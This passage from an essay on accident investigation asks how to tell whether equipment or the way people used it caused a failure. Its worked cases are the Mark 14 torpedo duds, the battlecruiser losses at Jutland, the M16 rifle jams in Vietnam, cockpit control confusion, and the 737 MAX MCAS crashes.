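From then on, these torpedoes had to strike a ship to explode. On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa, under Lieutenant Commander Lawrence Daspit, found one of Japan's largest tankers, the Tonan Maru No. 3, without an escort. Daspit's first six torpedoes, fired from a distance and at poor angles, produced two explosions and stopped the ship. He then moved to within 900 yards of the stationary ship and fired nine more, one at a time. According to the patrol report quoted by the Submarine Force Museum, all nine hit and none exploded. He watched the eleventh torpedo of the day strike the hull, turn right and jump clear of the water. He kept his last torpedo for the base to examine.

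Accounts differ on the day's totals. Pacific Wrecks (1943) gives 13 hits from 15 shots, with two explosions, while Rowland and Boyd mention 12 claimed hits. The calculation needs only the nine consecutive failures. If each hit has the same independent chance *p* of being a dud, the chance of nine duds in a row is *p*⁹. The submarine command reported nine exploder failures against about 600 hits, which implies a dud rate of about 1.5%.

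| Assumed dud rate | Chance that nine hits are all duds |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1 in 26 quadrillion |
| 10% | 1 in a billion |
| 50% | 1 in 512 |
| 70% | 1 in 25 |

People remember Tinosa because the run was remarkable, so a fair calculation should allow for all the other times a similar run might have occurred. Even if one could have begun with any of the 1,800 torpedoes in the command's report, the chance of seeing at least one such run at a dud rate of 10% is under two in a million, so a low dud rate is not credible.

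The calculation assumes that the nine failures were independent. But the torpedoes all came from one submarine, and a bad batch or a careless fitter could have spoiled every torpedo aboard, so the figures alone can't show whether the design or the preparation was at fault. Daspit's crew had removed and checked six of the nine before firing, and inspectors at Pearl Harbor found nothing wrong with the one he brought back. Within a month another submarine, Haddock, fired 11 torpedoes at a tanker it had already damaged, and none exploded. None of this completely ruled out poor preparation, but Daspit's tanker was stationary, which removed the usual doubt about aim. He saw a splash where the torpedo should have hit, just as his sonar operator lost the sound of its propellers.

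### The cliff and the crane

At the end of August 1943, Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines at Pearl Harbor, had live torpedoes fired at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, a Hawaiian island. Two exploded and the third did not. (In the Naval Submarine League and Council of American Ambassadors accounts, only two were fired, and one was a dud.) A diver attached a line to the dud, and Lockwood's men took its exploder apart. The mechanism had released the firing pin, but it had struck the primer cap too weakly to set it off.

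A cliff is a slow way to collect data, so three officers set up a crane. They filled warheads with concrete, fitted real exploders and dropped them 90 feet onto a steel plate. An object that falls 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, which is almost exactly the speed of a Mark 14. (The 900 feet in Rowland and Boyd must be a slip, since it would mean an impact at over 140 knots.)

| Angle of impact | Duds |
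|---|---|
| Square on | 7 of 10 |
| Glancing | None reported |

The accounts say that glancing blows invariably fired the exploder, though they do not say how many drops the officers made at that angle.

The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's direction of travel. A square hit stopped the torpedo with a force about 500 times that of gravity, which pressed the pin against its guides and produced about 190 pounds of friction, too much for the spring to push the pin through quickly enough. Milford adds that the impact could bend the guides, so that the pin missed the cap. The same contact mechanism had worked well in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots. At the Mark 14's 46.3 knots the forces nearly doubled, and apparently nobody had tested the exploder against a hard target at that speed. The Bureau fired torpedoes at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay at about the same time and reached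 the same conclusion.

Tinosa's crew stopped the tanker with their poorly angled early shots, but their later, well-angled shots did nothing. This makes the Bureau's comparison of good and bad captains look weaker, because the contact exploder was more likely to fail for the most accurate captains.

Again there were two ways to fix the problem. Captains could aim to hit at an angle, which Cox reports reduced the number of duds, or the Navy could change the exploder. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter firing pin, which caused less friction, and on 30 September 1943 the submarine Barb sailed with 20 modified torpedoes. Doctrine and equipment were not necessarily equally at fault just because changing either one helped. Any reasonable specification for a contact exploder requires it to work on a square hit, so a captain who aimed for one was using the torpedo properly.

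### How each fault hid the next

The order in which these faults appeared explains why the Bureau could go on blaming the crews for so long.

| Period | Faults still active | What a well-aimed torpedo often did | What the captain saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 to August 1942 | Depth, magnetic exploder, firing pin | Passed too far under the ship | A miss |
| August 1942 to June 1943 | Magnetic exploder, firing pin | Exploded short of the ship | An apparent hit with little damage |
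| June to September 1943 | Firing pin | Struck the hull and did not explode | A dud |

Early in 1942 the Bureau advised crews to set torpedoes to run ten feet below the target's keel, to suit the magnetic exploder. Because the torpedoes ran ten feet deeper than set, they passed 20 feet below the keel, where the exploder might not react and an explosion would do little harm. A torpedo that passes under a ship leaves it undamaged, as does one that the captain has aimed badly, so the reports were consistent with crews missing their targets. The contact exploder went largely unexamined because so few torpedoes touched a hull.

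After the depth was corrected, torpedoes ran towards the ship's side, entered its magnetic field some distance from the hull and exploded early. Matthews notes that sinkings did not rise dramatically after the repair. Anyone who judged the repair by sinkings could have concluded that the depth error had never mattered much and that the crews were even worse than the Bureau thought. The early explosions had also hidden the weak firing pin, and once Nimitz switched off the magnetic feature, duds became the main complaint.

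The faults also sometimes cancelled out. A torpedo aimed at a ship's side might run underneath it and still explode because the magnetic feature worked that time. Correcting only the depth could turn such a success into a dud.

The tests that finally worked each examined one function separately. The hole a torpedo makes in a net shows how deep it ran, whether or not its exploder works, and dropping a warhead from a crane tests the exploder without relying on the torpedo to keep its depth. The number of ships sunk is a poor guide to which part has failed, because it depends on every part working at once and on the captain's aim.

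### Changed settings and false hits

Captains who distrusted the torpedo began to alter it, which made the combat reports harder to use. Lieutenant Commander Tyrrell Jacobs of Sargo had the magnetic feature disconnected on his first war patrol, 18 months before Nimitz's order, and got into considerable trouble for it. According to NavWeaps, many others left port with the feature active, as ordered, and disconnected it once out of sight of land. Cox adds that some exaggerated the size of their targets in reports to justify firing more torpedoes at each.

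If half the torpedoes that a command lists as having an active magnetic exploder really have a disconnected one, any rate of premature explosions calculated from its reports will be half the true rate. Nobody knows how many captains made the change, so this may or may not help explain why the Bureau arrived at 2% and the submariners at 10%. The concealed changes also spoil the comparison between captains, because they were no longer all using the same equipment. Disconnecting the exploder was probably the right decision for each submarine, but by concealing it the captains withheld evidence that might have persuaded the Bureau.

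They also reported too many successes. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* lists 1,442 torpedoes fired and 211 ships claimed sunk in 1942. Post-war study of Japanese records reduced the number of ships to 109, which means it took about thirteen torpedoes to sink a ship rather than seven. Many of the false claims must have been honest, since premature explosions looked like hits. But they made the torpedo seem nearly twice as effective as it was, and the Bureau used such statistics to defend it.

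Direct evidence of what a torpedo had done was rare and usually accidental. In early 1943, one of Tunny's torpedoes hit a tanker with a thud but did not explode. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tunny I (SS-282)* records that the tanker's crew ran to the spot and examined it with flashlights.

### What crews and tactics contributed

Some of the failures were due to crews and captains rather than the torpedo. In Cox's judgment, some of the captains the Navy removed for incompetence or timidity deserved it, though the torpedoes had made their job harder. Crews sometimes prepared torpedoes badly. Captains also misjudged courses and speeds, especially at night, and in those cases even a sound torpedo would have missed.

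Doctrine also contributed to the failures. Torpedoes were so scarce in 1942 that commanders encouraged captains to fire only one or two at each target, which left no margin for a depth error. Matthews writes that captains had orders to rely exclusively on the magnetic exploder for the same reason. Peacetime training had used only practice heads, so most captains fired their first live torpedo at a Japanese ship. The Bureau had kept the exploder so secret that submarines did not receive it until the summer of 1941, and at first only captains and torpedo officers were allowed to know how it worked. Their torpedomen had to maintain a 90-pound device full of vacuum tubes that they barely understood. The captains had not chosen any of these policies, so an investigator should attribute the effects to doctrine rather than execution.

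No one knows how many of the misses in 1942 were due to bad aim, because nobody gave the same crews a sound torpedo that year. Torpedo performance was almost uniformly good by January 1944, but by then the shortage had ended and crews had two more years of experience, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the repairs alone.

### When the maker judges its own product

Newport had held a monopoly on developing and producing American torpedoes since 1923. It also tested them, and the Bureau that ran Newport decided whether complaints from the fleet had merit. Rowland and Boyd, writing for the Bureau, deny that the Bureau was covering up past errors and blame "misplaced confidence in its own past work". Their explanation is plausible but not reassuring, because an honest organisation can easily build the same mistaken assumption into a device and its test. Newport's engineers assumed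 that pressure at the torpedo's skin showed its depth, so in tests they measured depth with a second pressure gauge.

In 1939, after Newport reported unexplained premature explosions, the Bureau arranged for an outside physicist to visit. He and his assistants spent about a week examining the exploder, found four causes and reported that the engineers were not testing it properly. The Bureau's chief ordered corrections, but they proved inadequate, and the maker was still the only body that could say whether they had worked.

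Personal loyalty to a design can have the same effect. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had led the exploder's development in the 1920s, commanded the submarines in the Southwest Pacific in 1943. He was outside Nimitz's authority and kept the magnetic feature in use there for months after Nimitz banned it. He feared that if his command gave it up too, the Navy would abandon the idea for the rest of the war.

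Letting the users judge would not have solved the problem, because they had an interest in the answer too. A dud is a convenient explanation for a miss, and captains had overstated their sinkings. Milford also thinks that submariners later exaggerated their own part in the repairs and played down Newport's. The Bureau, for example, had recommended a stronger firing-pin spring before the end of 1942, and the final repair combined such a spring with the lighter pin from Pearl Harbor. The dispute over depth was settled better. The Bureau stated a specific objection to the net test, Lockwood changed the test to meet it, and the Bureau then got a similar result from its own test.

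German torpedoes had nearly the same faults, in depth control, the magnetic exploder and the contact exploder, and the German navy's shore establishment made many of the same excuses. The navy court-martialled four senior officers. The Americans responded with a 1943 directive from Rear Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, that the Navy should adopt no torpedo device until somebody had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle. As Rowland and Boyd quote it, the order covers how to test a torpedo but does not require anyone other than its maker to do the testing.

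## Comparing cases when the failure cannot be repeated

Lockwood's officers could drop a warhead on a steel plate repeatedly, but investigators can't rerun a naval battle, and sometimes the failed machine is in pieces on the seabed. When investigators can't change the equipment or the procedure themselves, they have to find cases where someone else already has.

Suppose the flood wrecked the cellar pump and its maker has gone out of business, but forty other factories own the same model. Some stop it at 80°C and others let it reach 95°C. Comparing these factories holds the equipment fixed and varies the practice, so if only the 95°C factories report seizures, the investigator has reason to suspect their rule. The investigator can also look for factories that let a different make of pump reach 95°C. This holds the practice fixed and varies the equipment, so it shows whether other pumps withstand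 the heat better.

Either comparison can mislead, because nobody assigned the rules or the pumps to the factories at random. A factory that lets its pumps overheat may also forget to oil them. The cases need to be alike in whatever else could affect the result, which usually means checking four things:

- The pumps faced the same trouble. A factory whose inlet never blocked can't show how well its procedure copes with a blockage.
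- They were of the same version and about the same age.
- The operators really did what the investigator thinks they did, whatever the notice on the wall required.
- Somebody counted the pumps that kept running as carefully as the ones that seized.

### Three ships and two explanations

Battlecruisers carried guns as large as a battleship's but gave up armour for speed. The British lost three of them, Indefatigable, Queen Mary and Invincible, at Jutland on 31 May 1916. By the count in Naval Gazing's *There Seems To Be Something Wrong With Our Bloody Ships Today* (2018), 17 of the 3,326 men aboard survived. Each ship had suffered few hits, according to *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?*, and each blew up in seconds.

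A gun turret stood at the top of a shaft leading down to a magazine, where the ship stored its cordite. Crews sent cordite charges up through a handling room and a working chamber to the gunhouse, the rotating part that held the guns. Cordite ignites easily, so the designers relied on closed cases and flash-proof doors to stop a fire in the turret from reaching the magazine.

The traditional explanation is that a German shell came through the thin armour and burst in the magazine. British battlecruisers did have less protection than their opponents. Queen Mary carried 3,900 tons of armour, while the smaller German Seydlitz carried 5,200. Beatty and his subordinates also insisted that their crews had followed the prescribed procedures for handling ammunition. If they were right, doctrine had little to do with the losses.

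Lambert's explanation, set out in Wavell Room's *Reflections on the Battle of Jutland*, begins with British officers' belief that rapid fire at the start of an action would upset the enemy's aim and bring early hits. Rapid fire uses a lot of ammunition, so captains, with their admirals' agreement, loaded more than the magazines could hold and kept the surplus in the gunhouses, working chambers, handling rooms and passageways. Naval Gazing adds that crews opened the protective cases early and removed most of the anti-flash doors. A turret fire could then spread down to the magazine, however thick the magazine's armour. The doors were part of the equipment as delivered, but the crews had removed them, so their absence counts as doctrine.

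### What the surviving ships show

Nobody could trace the path of the fatal shells, but damage to the other British ships shows how deep German shells usually went. Naval Gazing reports that the shells burst within 16 to 24 feet of first striking a ship's structure. They were falling at about 20°, so even a shell that travelled 24 feet would drop only about eight feet (24 × sin 20° = 8.2), which isn't far enough to reach a magazine.

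Surviving ships can be a misleading sample, because if a shell had burst in a ship's magazine, the ship would have blown up and left no damage to measure. Naval Gazing avoids this problem by considering the machinery. Magazines filled only a minority of the hull, and a shell among the engines would not normally destroy the ship. If shells had often gone deep enough to reach magazines, a few of the survivors should have had shells in their machinery, but none did. Shell fragments did reach a magazine in the battleship Barham, tearing a 12-by-15-inch hole in the deck above it, but the powder underneath did not burn.

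A better comparison is with Beatty's flagship Lion, which had nearly the same design as Queen Mary and fought the same enemy on the same afternoon. Alexander Grant, the warrant officer in charge of Lion's ordnance, had restored the magazine regulations with his captain's support. He trained the crews until they could follow the rules and still supply cordite faster than the guns could fire it. *The Battle of Jutland* (North, 2016) cites a historian who notes that no other ship had made this reform by the time of the battle.

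A German shell hit Lion's Q turret, amidships. Either the dying turret commander or Grant ordered the crew to flood the magazine (accounts differ). A few minutes later, eight charges on the way up to the guns ignited and killed more than sixty men. The explosion badly damaged the magazine doors, which might have given way without the water behind them. According to Naval Gazing, Lion would almost certainly have blown up if the magazine had been open and dry.

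Lion's survival can't be due to better armour, because the fire had already started inside the turret. Lion is therefore strong evidence that handling mattered, but Grant had also found the ship's cordite in a terrible state and replaced all of it with fresh supplies. Wartime cordite often contained impurities that made it less stable as it aged, so Lion may have differed from the lost ships in propellant as well as handling. The crew's good execution also helped, because they flooded the magazine promptly.

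### A larger fire in a German ship

At the Battle of Dogger Bank in January 1915, Seydlitz survived a fire that burned 14,332 pounds of propellant, about six times the 2,344 pounds that nearly destroyed Lion. Safety improvements made after the fire can't explain how Seydlitz survived it. A common account holds that the Germans made such improvements and that these saved their ships at Jutland, but Naval Gazing denies this and considers German flash protection at Jutland no better than British.

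The propellant is a likelier explanation. German propellant contained nitrocellulose but not the nitroglycerine found in cordite, so it ignited more slowly, and metal cases protected much of it. In American tests during the Second World War, a flash that would ignite one unit of the US Navy's nitrocellulose propellant set off 75 units of cordite. The tests did not use German propellant, so they are only indirect evidence about Seydlitz. Her crew also flooded her magazines, as Lion's crew did. But the size of the fire suggests that the Germans, too, had a great deal of propellant outside the magazines, and that their ship could tolerate it better.

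Comparing the two fleets as a whole is less informative than it looks. In the opening phase at Jutland the Germans scored an estimated 44 hits on the British battlecruisers and received 17. Two British ships blew up, or one for every 22 hits. If each hit on a German ship had carried the same risk, the chance that 17 hits would destroy none of them was (21/22)¹⁷, or about 45%. The German battlecruisers took many more hits later in the day without blowing up, which makes luck a poorer explanation. Still, a hit on the bow doesn't test how a ship handles a turret fire. The most useful cases are those in which a fire had already started:

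| Ship | Propellant | Handling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefatigable, Queen Mary, Invincible | Cordite, probably ageing | Probably loose | Blew up |
| Lion | Fresh cordite | Strict | Survived narrowly |
| Seydlitz at Dogger Bank | Slower to ignite, much of it in metal cases | Much propellant exposed | Survived a much larger fire |

The pattern resembles that of the blocked pump inlet, where a change to either the equipment or its use would have prevented the failure. But no ship in the table had strict handling, old cordite and a turret fire, so nobody can say whether Grant's rules would have saved Lion if he had kept the cordite he found.

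### How the Admiralty's inquiries divided

The first inquiry blamed the way crews handled cordite. Rear Admiral Frederick Tudor, who was responsible for the navy's equipment, reviewed the evidence with the heads of ordnance and ship construction and interviewed the few survivors. In Lambert's account, quoted by Wavell Room, they concluded that gun crews had ignored the cordite regulations to fire faster, and that the senior officers who condoned this were also to blame. The National Archives' *Private Navy Report on the Loss of the Indefatigable 1916* (1916) describes "a direct train of Cordite from the turret to the magazine".

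The fleet's commanders objected, and a second investigation blamed inadequate armour and the failure of the anti-flash arrangements. An editor's note to a cable from Sims (1917), in *Rear Admiral William S. Sims to Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels*, summarises both findings. In December 1916 Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, became professional head of the navy. He suppressed the memoranda that blamed handling and forced the Admiralty to retract a letter to Beatty that stated the same conclusion. Lambert maintained that nobody had reported this official opinion before his 1998 article.

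Both sides had a stake in where the blame fell. Tudor and his colleagues were responsible for the ships, guns and propellant, while Beatty and Jellicoe had at least tacitly allowed the dangerous handling. Later historians have had to treat the commanders' testimony with care, and Brooks (2016) reassesses how reliable their accounts are in his history of the battle.

The two inquiries disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. A failure of the anti-flash arrangements also means that fire travelled from the turret to the magazine. The inquiries still differed on whether the doors had been inadequate or the crews had made them ineffective. After the losses, commanders quickly enforced the magazine regulations and put the flash-tight doors back, and a committee of fleet officers recommended airtight hatches between turrets and magazines. These measures would not stop a shell that came through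 the deck into a magazine. The officers evidently thought a turret fire was a danger, though they may have been guarding against every danger.

### What the wrecks can and cannot settle

The wreck of Invincible supports the turret explanation. A marine who survived from Q turret recalled a shell striking between its guns and flashes passing down to the magazines. The gunnery officer saw the turret's roof blow off. McCartney (2012), in *Jutland 1916*, describes finding two turrets on the seabed behind the main wreck, probably thrown there when the magazine beneath them exploded. Q turret still contained sticks of unburned cordite, so the magazine's stock probably did not all explode at once.

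Divers had less success in establishing how the crew had handled the cordite. Invincible's X turret is the best preserved of the large turrets at Jutland, but the spaces beneath it have collapsed too far for McCartney to check whether they were overstocked. In *The Armoured Cruiser HMS Defence*, McCartney reports examining an ammunition hoist on Defence, which also blew up that day, to see whether its flash doors had been open. The hoist had collapsed where the upper doors should have been. He found similar damage around a magazine in Queen Mary. These surveys do not support the claim in some popular accounts that divers have confirmed the stacking of charges in the lost battlecruisers.

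The case depends more on inference for Queen Mary and Indefatigable. John Campbell, who analysed the battle damage in detail, called the evidence about both ships meagre but had "little doubt" that flash from burning cordite had reached a magazine. He was probably right, since the German shells that investigators could trace didn't go deep enough to provide a good alternative explanation. Thicker turret armour might have kept some shells out and prevented the fires. But Lion survived after a shell entered a turret, so thin armour alone can't explain the losses.

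The evidence for loose handling is also strong, though it comes from Grant's experience and the Admiralty's interviews rather than the wrecks. It doesn't rule out the equipment as a contributing cause. Lambert considers the handling more important but includes the volatility of cordite in his explanation. His ranking is plausible because Grant showed that crews could follow the rules without firing more slowly. We can't tell from the surviving cases how much the handling and the cordite each contributed.

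### When the remedies arrive together

After Jutland the navy tightened the handling rules, improved the flash protection and added armour. The German fleet never again offered a full-scale surface battle, so these changes were never tested under comparable conditions. If the battlecruisers had survived several turret fires, those who blamed armour and those who blamed handling could both have claimed to be right, because the navy had changed both.

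The navy replaced its old cordite later than it made the other changes, and the delay produced evidence about the cordite's role. In April 1917 the navy planned to replace much of it with propellant made by a stricter process. Later that year, before the replacement programme could prevent it, the battleship Vanguard exploded at anchor. No shell had hit the ship, so armour was irrelevant, and the tighter handling rules were already in force. The investigation never established the cause, but decaying cordite is the leading candidate. If the navy had changed the cordite at the same time as everything else, Vanguard might have survived, but this evidence would not exist.

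The battlecruiser Hood, which blew up in action in 1941, is a poorer comparison because its armour was broadly equal to a battleship's and the navy had changed its cordite in the 1920s. In Naval Gazing's view, a shell did reach the magazines. Even if that is correct, it doesn't support the armour explanation for Jutland.

A navy that may have to fight tomorrow can't leave half its ships unsafe for a comparison, but it can test the remedies separately elsewhere. Sims reported in April 1917 that the British were using an old battleship to find out what an explosion in the upper part of a turret would do.

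### The M16 rifle in Vietnam

The US Army had a similar difficulty fifty years later, when soldiers in Vietnam complained that their new M16 rifles jammed. According to Bunk, many wrote to their parents, who sent the letters to Congress. Representative Richard Ichord led the inquiry that produced the House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967).

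One suspected cause was the propellant. Du Pont had made the original powder, an extruded type called IMR, but from 1964 most cartridges contained ball propellant from another company. Time's *Defense Powder Pains* attributes the change to Du Pont's trouble mass-producing powder that met the rifle's specification. Hadzima, who reproduced part of the Ichord hearings, says that ball propellant was cheaper and blames the propellant rather than the soldier or the rifle.

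Another possible cause was the chamber, the part of the barrel that holds the cartridge. The early rifles had no chromium plating there, and the steel could corrode until a spent case stuck. WeaponsMan describes an Army team that found pitted chambers in many rifles and estimated that 10% of the M16s in Vietnam would need a new barrel every three months. The team examined rifles that soldiers had handed in for maintenance, which were probably worse than average.

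The Army also had reasons to suspect maintenance. A 1966 survey, quoted in AmmoLand's *Story Behind the M16 Comic Book Manual* (2019), attributed malfunctions mainly to poor cleaning, wrong lubrication and worn parts. But some soldiers had received little or no training in cleaning the rifle, and many lacked cleaning kits. Some units got their rifles only ten days before they left for Vietnam. A dirty rifle may therefore reflect a failure of doctrine, even if the soldier was responsible for cleaning it.

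Bruno, Krause and colleagues (1968), in *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation*, collected these rates for the Army:

| Source of data | Average rounds per malfunction |
|---|---|
| Factory acceptance tests | 1,922 |
| Endurance test | 3,040 |
| Troop training | 2,293 |
| Trials in Panama | 296 |
| Reports from Southeast Asia | 12,400 |

Taken literally, the figures mean the rifle was 42 times as reliable in the war as in the Panama trials. But the war figures assume that soldiers reported every malfunction, which the study itself calls questionable. A soldier who cleared a jam during an ambush may well not have reported it. The Panama result is therefore better evidence of how the rifle performed in a hot, wet climate, though it doesn't separate the effects of the climate from those of the other trial conditions.

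At Fort Polk, a training base, the study attributed about 78% of reported malfunctions to inadequate cleaning. The rifle's design may also have contributed to these malfunctions, because the Fort Polk rifles had unplated chambers and a plated chamber might have kept working with the same amount of dirt. An Army test of a short-barrelled version, USATECOM's *Product Improvement Test Final Report Submachine Gun 5.56 MM XM177E2* (1968), found that weapons with plated chambers extracted spent cases better than an earlier model. It also found that ball propellant left more fouling in the mechanism than the alternative propellant. Recording how each rifle failed can therefore help separate the causes, since a stuck case and a fouled mechanism point to different remedies.

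The Army had also fitted a new buffer, a weight that slows the moving parts. Bruno and colleagues found that, with this buffer, the M16 was less reliable with IMR powder than with ball propellant. A comparison of the two powders in 1968 would be weak evidence about whether ball propellant had caused problems in earlier rifles, because the old buffer might have given the opposite result. By July 1968 the Army had changed both the buffer and the chamber, and they had too little data to estimate precisely how reliable the new combination was.

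### What staggered changes would have shown

Imagine that the Army had given the remedies to three similar battalions at different times. In this invented example each battalion fires 100,000 rounds a month, and the table gives the number of malfunctions:

| Battalion | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No change: 300 | Cleaning kits and training: 180 | Plated chambers added: 60 |
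| B | No change: 300 | Plated chambers: 150 | Cleaning kits and training added: 60 |
| C | No change: 300 | No change: 270 | No change: 280 |

Battalion C's malfunctions fell to 270 in the second month, which shows that something other than the remedies, such as drier weather, had a small effect. Compared with 270, cleaning kits and training prevented a third of the malfunctions, and plated chambers prevented nearly half. If all the battalions had received everything in the second month, the Army would have seen malfunctions fall to about 60 but would not have known whether the rifles still needed new barrels once the men had learned to clean them.

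The numbers have to be large. With a tenth as many rounds, the second month's results for A and C would be 18 and 27, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Even the larger numbers are less certain than they look if a few bad rifles cause most of the jams.

Staggering the changes would have left battalion C with the worse rifles for two extra months. But the Defense Department had ordered changes to about 135,000 rifles in Vietnam, and no workshop could have modified them all at once, so some battalions would have had to wait anyway. The Army could have drawn lots to set the order and recorded which parts, powder and cleaning kit each battalion had when its rifles jammed.

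## Deciding whether the users could have done what was asked

Many of the soldiers the Army could blame for dirty rifles in Vietnam had no cleaning kits. An investigator who finds that an operator did not follow the procedure still has to find out why. The operator may have been lazy, he may never have seen the procedure, or the procedure may have been impossible to carry out. Laziness calls for discipline, ignorance for training, and an impossible procedure for a new procedure or a new machine. An investigator who stops at the broken rule will usually recommend discipline, because it is the only one of these remedies that seems to need no further facts.

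### The checks, in order

Suppose the factory's procedure covers a blocked inlet. The operator must stop the pump, close a valve in the cellar floor and clear the inlet. One night he does none of this, and the pump seizes. The investigator should ask:

1. Did he know the procedure?
2. Could he recognise the situation it covers?
3. Did he have time to act?
4. Did the controls allow him to do it?
5. Would comparable trained people have done the same?

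Asking first whether the operator knew about the valve saves work, because if he didn't, there is no need to ask how quickly he could have turned it. A signature on a training sheet shows only that he attended, so it is better to have operators from other shifts describe the procedure from memory. The investigator can also show them dial readings from several different faults and see whether they can identify the blocked inlet. The time available starts at the first sign the operator could have noticed, and it has to include the walk from wherever he was working. If the casing goes from 80°C to 90°C in two minutes and the walk takes three, he will arrive too late however alert he is. The valve may also turn easily in training, when the cellar is dry, but be impossible to turn under a metre of water.

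The last question is usually called the substitution test. Neil Johnston, an airline pilot and safety researcher, proposed it in 1995, and the psychologist James Reason adopted it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The investigator imagines someone with the same training and experience in the person's place, and asks whether they would have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", blaming the individual is a mistake. Reason suggested asking the person's colleagues. They know the job, but they may protect a friend or overrate themselves, so a trial in which they face the same readings is better evidence than their opinion.

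### Errors that the equipment invites

Sometimes comparable users keep making the same mistake because of the equipment. A *design-induced error* is a mistake that the equipment's layout or behaviour makes likely. Some military test programmes attribute these errors to the equipment.

Much of the early evidence came from Wright Field, an American air base in Ohio where Paul Fitts helped to set up a psychology branch in 1945. Two years later he and Richard Jones analysed 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, which they had collected through interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). They asked pilots to describe a mistake that they had made themselves or watched somebody else make. The Air Force's files called these experiences "pilot error". Fitts and Jones sorted them by what had gone wrong between the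 hand and the control:

| What the pilot did | Share of the 460 errors |
|---|---|
| Confused one control with another | 50% |
| Moved the right control too far, too little or to the wrong position | 18% |
| Forgot to use, check or unlock a control | 18% |
| Moved a control in the wrong direction | 6% |
| Operated a control by accident | 5% |
| Could not reach a control, or had to look away from the flying to do so | 3% |

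In about one error in six, the pilot confused the flaps, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed, with the landing gear. Engine levers caused even more trouble. From left to right, they ran throttle, propeller, mixture in the B-25 bomber; propeller, throttle, mixture in the C-47 transport; and mixture, throttle, propeller in the C-82. A pilot trained on the B-25 who moved to a C-47 and reached for the left-hand lever out of habit would change the propeller setting when he wanted power.

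The percentages describe the errors that pilots remembered and chose to report, not how often pilots made each mistake. Nobody counted the flights on which pilots moved the right lever, and a pilot is more likely to remember a mix-up that nearly killed him than a badly adjusted knob. A companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), used the same method on 270 errors in reading instruments and has the same limits. Still, the mistakes clustered where controls looked alike or changed places, whereas carelessness alone should have spread them widely over the cockpit. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the categories to drivers and computer users and found very similar control errors in both groups, though the categories for misread instruments fit less well.

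### What Chapanis found

The standard example of a design-induced error is older than the survey, and people often retell it wrongly. Alphonse Chapanis joined the laboratory at Wright Field in 1942 as its first psychologist. According to the Association for Psychological Science, he investigated B-17 bombers that were crashing on landing and noticed that the flaps and landing gear had identical switches, side by side. In REDEF's version, pilots coming in to land reached for the landing gear switch, moved the flaps by mistake and flew into the ground with their wheels up.

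Stanley Roscoe, an engineering psychologist who knew the field's early history well, told the popular version the other way round in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997). In his account, the aircraft had already landed when the pilot or copilot, meaning to raise the flaps, raised the wheels instead, and the aircraft dropped onto its belly. The difference affects the remedy, because a rule that crews must leave the flaps alone until they have parked would prevent the accidents Roscoe described but not those in the popular version.

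Roscoe also reports that crews of the B-17, the B-25 and the P-47 fighter made this mistake, but C-47 crews did not. This comparison makes the case persuasive because the C-47's landing gear and flap controls were apart and worked differently. As a wartime fix, mechanics attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing gear control and a wedge shape to the flap control, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. According to Roscoe, crews of the modified aircraft stopped raising their wheels on the runway.

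He gives no accident counts from before or after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. The list of aircraft may also be wrong. In the online forum discussion *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, a contributor objects that the P-47's two levers moved at right angles to each other. An anonymous post is poor evidence, but anyone with the aircraft's drawings could check this. The explanation is well supported for the B-17 even if it fails for the P-47.

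### What Boeing expected of 737 MAX pilots

The pilots Chapanis studied moved the wrong switch, but in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes the equipment moved a control, and the pilots had to work out what was happening and stop it.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with the nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A sensor on the side of the nose measures the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the reading was too high, MCAS turned the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps up, and it relied on a single sensor although the aircraft had two.

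The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) explains how to recognise MCAS in flight data. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second for about nine seconds per activation, or roughly two and a half degrees each time. Pilots could reverse this with electric trim, using thumb switches on the control column that run the same motor. But if the sensor still read high five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS started again. With a broken sensor, this could continue for the whole flight.

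Boeing had considered a false activation of MCAS and judged that pilots would handle it by pulling on the column, using the electric trim and following the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser. Under that checklist, pilots disengage the autopilot and, if the stabiliser keeps moving, flip two cutout switches to disconnect its motor, then set the stabiliser by turning a wheel beside the seat. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed US Federal Aviation Administration guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. On this basis it rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic", without examining repeated false activations. Pilots did not learn that MCAS existed, and the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* criticises the removal of references to it.

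### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated one of its angle-of-attack sensors. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) that mechanics should have caught the error with a check after fitting the sensor. The captain countered MCAS's nose-down commands more than twenty times. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed in shorter bursts and lost control of the aircraft.

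The evening before, another Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same bad sensor, used the cutout switches and landed safely. Comparing the two crews is not a fair substitution test, because the earlier crew had a third pilot in the cockpit who was free to watch and think. The earlier crew also left the false stall warning and their use of the checklist out of the aircraft's log, and the next crew took off without knowing about either.

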